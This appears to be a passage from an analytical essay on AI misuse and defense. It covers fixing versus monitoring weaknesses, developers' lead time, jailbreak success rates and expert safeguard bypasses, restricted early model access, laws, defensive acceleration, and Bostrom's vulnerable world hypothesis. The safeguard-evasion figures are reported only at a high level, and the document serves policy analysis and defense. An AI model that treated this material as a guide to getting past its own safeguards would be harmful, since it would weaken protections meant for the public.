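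### Plugging holes and watching them

AI often helps attackers and defenders search for the same weaknesses. Whether this helps defenders depends on what they can do about a weakness once they find it.

Suppose a building has 100 weak points, and attackers and defenders each find some of them at random. In the first case, the defenders can fix every weak point they find, as in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of software flaws. In the second, they can't fix any and have only enough guards to watch ten. The table shows how many unprotected weak points the attackers can expect to find in each case.

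| Weak points each side finds | Defenders plug what they find | Defenders can watch only ten |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 | 45 |
| 90 | 9 | 81 |
| 100 | 0 | 90 |

Better search eventually helps a defender who can fix weak points, because there are only so many to find, but it hurts one who can only watch them, because attackers find more points while the number of guards stays the same. The guards could do better by watching the most dangerous points first, and AI might also let each guard watch more. If the same guards could watch 60 points, attackers who had found 90 could expect 36 to be unprotected instead of 81.

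Vulnerabilities can mostly be fixed in software that its maker still supports, but those in an old factory controller that nobody can update can only be monitored. For diseases, a vaccine is closer to fixing the vulnerability, and testing is closer to monitoring it.

Defenders mostly have to keep watching for drones, because a drone can approach from almost any direction and shooting it down doesn't stop the next one from taking the same route. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled more than 100 small drones into Russia by truck and damaged bombers at bases far from the front. AI can help aim both the drones and the weapons that shoot them down, but the defender still has to protect every place worth attacking, while the attacker chooses one. A solid roof over the target comes closer to a lasting barrier.

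Forgery favors attackers when defenders can't check the thing itself. A buyer can run a program to see whether it crashes, and a better test catches more bad programs. But an employee who gets a call that sounds like the boss has to decide whether it is real. The forger can use the same AI detector and keep improving the fake until it passes, so a better detector may only lead to better fakes. The employee can avoid this problem by calling the boss back on a known number.

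### The developers' lead

The fourth question is about time. Defenders may be able to use a new AI ability before attackers can get it, and Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why. They write a model's performance as

`p = f(i)`

Here i is the money a developer spends on computing to train the model, and f is how efficiently that money produces performance. As chips and training methods improve, f rises for everyone. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021.

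As training gets cheaper, more people can afford to train a model with a given ability, and a given budget buys a better model. If training gets ten times cheaper every two years, an ability that costs $1 billion today would cost $10 million in four years. By then, a developer with $1 billion could train a model that would cost $100 billion today. Pilz and colleagues conclude that the biggest spenders will usually discover new abilities first, including dangerous ones, and will still have better models when others reach the same abilities. They could use those models for defense, for example to find software flaws before attackers with weaker models can exploit them.

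This lead doesn't protect anyone if attackers can avoid the cost of training a model by using weights that a developer published or a thief stole. The lead is also much smaller against a rich state than against an individual. If developers don't notice a dangerous ability before they release a model, attackers may discover it at the same time as defenders.

Having a better model than attackers may not help defenders. Pilz and colleagues point out that performance on some tasks has a ceiling. Programs could read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so later improvements hardly mattered. If a model is already good enough for an attack, a defender gains little from having one that is slightly better at the same task, although a rich defender can still run more copies. In biology, even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed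 with a weaker one.

Defenders also need time and permission to use their tools. A security tool may need access to sensitive networks, and developers may have little commercial reason to build tools for poor hospitals. If defenders get a new tool seven months before attackers get the same ability, a bank that installs it in two months is protected in time, but a hospital that takes two years is exposed for 17 months.

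Suppose that across a country, half of the defenders who still lack a tool adopt it every six months. If defenders have a seven-month lead, about 45% are still unprotected when it ends. Doubling the lead to 14 months would reduce that to 20%, but so would halving the number of unprotected defenders every three months instead of every six. Faster adoption is often the more realistic goal, because no single developer or government controls when a rival will release an open-weight model.

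### How reliable safeguards are

Safeguards can delay misuse of a hosted model, but they don't prevent it completely. Fable, for example, passes risky requests to a less capable model. This limits harm only if the system recognizes a request as dangerous, and only to the extent that the weaker model is less useful to an attacker.

Public evidence suggests that safeguards have improved a lot but still fail. In early 2025 Anthropic tested filters on 10,000 automated attempts to get dangerous answers. The filters cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. But when Anthropic then invited the public to try, four people got past all eight levels of the test within a week. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute reported that its experts had found a way around the safeguards of every system they tested. The time this took them rose, however, from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between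 two models released six months apart.

Requiring seven hours of expert work may stop an impulsive person, but probably not a well-funded group. The result also depends on whether anyone responds to the attempts. If each attempt has a 4.4% chance of working and nobody responds, someone who makes 50 independent attempts has about a 90% chance of at least one success. If each failed attempt has a one-in-five chance of getting the account closed, the chance of succeeding first falls to about 19%. People can open new accounts, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter did, so checking customers' identities also matters.

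A safeguard's failure rate in a test is a poor estimate of how many attackers will get dangerous help, because that number also depends on how many attempts a person can make, how quickly the developer reacts, and how easily the person can return after being blocked. None of these figures matter much for an open-weight model, because users can remove its safeguards.

### Restricted release and early access

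A developer can also decide who gets the full model. Anthropic offers Fable 5.2 to everyone, but it offers Mythos 5.2, a less restricted version, only to vetted organizations.

Early access can give defenders a head start. TechSpot reports that about 150 organizations received an early version of Mythos in April 2026 under a program called Project Glasswing. By June they had reported more than 10,000 critical flaws in their own systems, an average of about 70 each. This is good evidence that early access helps defenders find weaknesses, but it doesn't show how many of the flaws they fixed or how many an attacker would have found.

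The head start was fairly short. Kimi K3.1 Pro passed Fable 5's general score in November, about seven months after the first organizations received the Mythos preview. Open-weight models are further behind in cyberattacks than in general ability, so those organizations may have somewhat longer before attackers can download a model equally good at finding flaws.

Early access may also miss defenders who need help. ITPro names Microsoft, Amazon and Cisco among the first partners. Starting with them makes sense because fixes to their products protect a huge number of customers. But a water utility that runs its own old software doesn't benefit from those fixes. It may also lack the staff to apply for access or to repair the flaws a model finds. An engineer for a month might help such a utility more than a better model would.

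Each organization with access is another source through which outsiders could get it. If each of 150 organizations had a 1% chance per year (an invented figure) of letting an outsider use its account, the chance of at least one leak within a year would be about 78%. Protecting the model's weights matters much more, because a developer can close a stolen account but can't recall stolen weights.

In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) reconsidered the danger of open-weight models after the PHP emergency and other serious flaws became public in October. Lambert thinks discoveries of new flaws will keep rising for a long time. But more people are now working on repairs, and Lambert sees the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system is working. That reading is reasonable if the strain is temporary. If discoveries keep outpacing repairs, early access mostly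 leaves defenders with more known flaws that they haven't yet fixed.

### Laws on misuse

Laws against murder, hacking and illegal weapons already apply to someone who uses AI. Newer laws mostly cover what developers must do to make misuse less likely.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks. The plan must explain how the developer judges whether its safeguards are adequate and how it protects unreleased model weights from theft. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires similar plans and requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours. These rules make it harder for a company to quietly abandon its own precautions.

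But California doesn't set a minimum strength for safeguards. A developer could still comply with the law if it published and followed a plan that allows it to release a model's weights. Smaller companies, which could also release a dangerous open-weight model, don't have to publish a plan.

A federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would go further by requiring developers of advanced models to take part in a Department of Energy testing program before deploying them. The tests would cover, among other dangers, the chance that an adversary could use a model as a weapon. They could catch a dangerous ability while the developer can still keep the model private, which an incident report can't do. Government testers would have to keep up with models that change every few months.

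Governments can also intervene in particular releases. Gangwar (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics at a lower price*, mentions that government directives had led to the withdrawal of earlier Fable and Mythos models. Such withdrawals are possible because the models run on computers that Anthropic controls. The same order would achieve little a week after a developer had published a model's weights.

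### Speeding up defensive technology

If restrictions on dangerous abilities are temporary, it makes sense to use the time they provide to build better defenses. In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a strategy for doing this called d/acc, or defensive acceleration. He wants people to speed up technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack, such as indoor air cleaning, rapid vaccine development and software with mathematical proofs of its security.

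Buterin also wants these defenses to work without giving one government or company control over everyone else. An air filter works whoever is in charge, unlike a police force with sweeping powers, which protects people only while decent people run it. He argues that easily defended places, such as mountainous Switzerland, have often been able to keep more freedom. His proposal therefore appeals to people who fear both mass killing and the powers a state might claim to prevent it.

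Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, had already proposed a related principle called differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies as well as speeding up protective ones, so that protection arrives first if possible. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, sees considerable overlap between the two proposals but thinks neither solves the problem that markets produce too little safety, because safety often benefits everyone, including people who don't pay for it. Nielsen suggests new ways to fund safety work, or a tax on the harms AI companies cause.

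Critics object that defensive acceleration leaves out institutions and rivalry between states. The objection about institutions is strong for the defenses discussed so far. Someone has to set standards for clean air, pay for masks that may never be used and make utilities replace old equipment, and better technology doesn't determine who will. Buterin's supporters can correctly reply that cheaper technology makes each of these decisions easier, but masks were already cheap and were still missing from American stockpiles in March 2020.

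Rivalry between states is harder to deal with. An intelligence agency that discovers a software flaw may keep it secret for its own attacks instead of helping everyone fix it. A missile shield may look like preparation for a first strike, because a country that can stop retaliation has less to fear from starting a war. Air filters, vaccines and secure software are less likely to look like preparation for an attack, so they are probably the best place to start. But a government may want to keep the best tools from its rivals, even though an epidemic that starts in a rival's territory could reach its own people.

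### If mass destruction became easy

Defensive technology might not be enough if someone discovered an extremely easy way to kill millions of people. Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Real nuclear weapons need materials that are very hard to produce, but nobody knew that before physicists did the research. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn that can't be put back, and thinks humanity has so far been lucky not to draw one that destroys civilization by default.

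Bostrom hypothesizes that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop every individual or small group from committing a serious crime, and the world can't reliably solve its most important problems of cooperation. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. By devastation, Bostrom means the death of at least 15% of the world's people, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. These thresholds are far higher than those in California's law or OpenAI's framework.

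Ordinary deterrence would fail in such a world because it would have to work on everyone. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million can't be deterred. Among 8 billion people, that is more than 8,000. If police stopped 99.9% of them, about eight would remain, and each could destroy a city.

Reducing the number of people who would use a new weapon would help surprisingly little. Suppose there are 1,000 of them, and nobody knows how many uses it would take to devastate civilization. If each tenfold range between 1 and 1,000 is equally likely to contain the answer, halving the number of people to 500 prevents the disaster only about 10% of the time. With 1 million people and a range of 1 to 1 million, halving the number of people prevents it only about 5% of the time. These figures roughly match the 5% to 10% reduction in risk that Bostrom suggests.

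He concludes that a general solution would need far stronger preventive policing. He imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones, with AI checking the recordings for signs of an attack. He estimates that this would cost about $140 per person a year, or less than 1% of world output. He thinks that after attacks had destroyed a few cities, the public would probably support locking up 100 innocent people for every real plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that would mean imprisoning 800,000 innocent people.

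Policing in most countries would not be enough, because an attacker could prepare in a country that refused to monitor its citizens. So Bostrom thinks the world would also need a way to make every state cooperate. If states wait until the danger is obvious, they may act too late, because treaties can take decades. Even during the Cold War, when the danger of nuclear war was well known, governments achieved only limited disarmament.

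Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true and whether such surveillance would be worth its dangers. He also describes narrower measures for biology, such as vetting staff at some laboratories and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA for everyone else. These measures preserve an obstacle for attackers without monitoring the whole population, and they would be useful even if his hypothesis is false.

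### Objections to the vulnerable world hypothesis

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), a reply to an early version of Bostrom's paper, the economist Robin Hanson doubted the common claim that individuals and small groups are becoming able to do more damage, because he had never seen data showing such a trend. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who argued in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than one could 2,000 years earlier, and the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had found no strong trend in the damage small actors do. Heavier weapons kill more people but need large support teams.

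Some historical evidence supports Kelly. In 2003 one man killed 192 people by setting fire to a subway train in Daegu, South Korea, and fire is an old weapon. But the lack of a past trend is weak evidence about AI, whose main effect might be to replace the support team. One of Hanson's readers also pointed out that a thief doesn't have to pay for a weapon's development. The same is true of someone who downloads an AI model.

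Hanson also objects that extreme cases make bad policy. A government can imagine an unlikely disaster that only more surveillance would prevent, but also one that surveillance would cause, such as a permanent dictatorship. If nobody can estimate either probability, the comparison depends mostly on which disaster people happen to think of. Hanson thinks researchers should look as hard for unfamiliar dangers of stronger government as for unfamiliar benefits.

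Bostrom acknowledges several of these dangers. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and leave people with unpopular beliefs unable to hide. If a harmful ideology captured a world government, no other country would be left to show a better way. He says little about these problems because he considers them well known. That is fair given the essay's narrower purpose, but anyone who uses it to argue for surveillance has to address them.

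Nielsen takes the hypothesis seriously but contrasts it with a "Friendly World", in which disaster is very unlikely even without such controls. Reality may be somewhere in between. A technology's danger also depends on what else exists. Fire, for example, is a smaller threat in a city with fire-resistant buildings and a fire department. A society can therefore make itself less vulnerable without watching everyone, and Nielsen suspects there are other ways to avoid disaster too.

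Nielsen is also very wary of surveillance because of the history of the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, and similar organizations. But he asks whether people could design a system with strong guarantees that it would detect catastrophic plots and protect freedom and privacy. He notes that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi knew about most citizens, and seems to have done relatively little harm with it. He thinks there is plenty of room for improvement because most surveillance systems have had little outside oversight or competition. The comparison with Apple is only partly reassuring, because Apple can't imprison anyone, and a government that inherits a well-designed system may remove its protections.

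Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that surveillance could create some of the people it is meant to stop. The effect is named after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who turns against humanity after suffering under a totalitarian movement. The mechanism is plausible, though a novel is not evidence of how often it happens. If monitoring doubled the number of people who wanted mass death, police would have to halve the share of plots they fail to stop to keep the number of attacks the same.

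Ćirković would rather have researchers map possible technologies in advance, so that governments can identify the dangerous ones before anyone develops them. This would avoid monitoring everyone and could show which protective technologies are needed first. But a detailed map of dangerous technologies would also be useful to an attacker, so whoever made it would have to decide who could see it.
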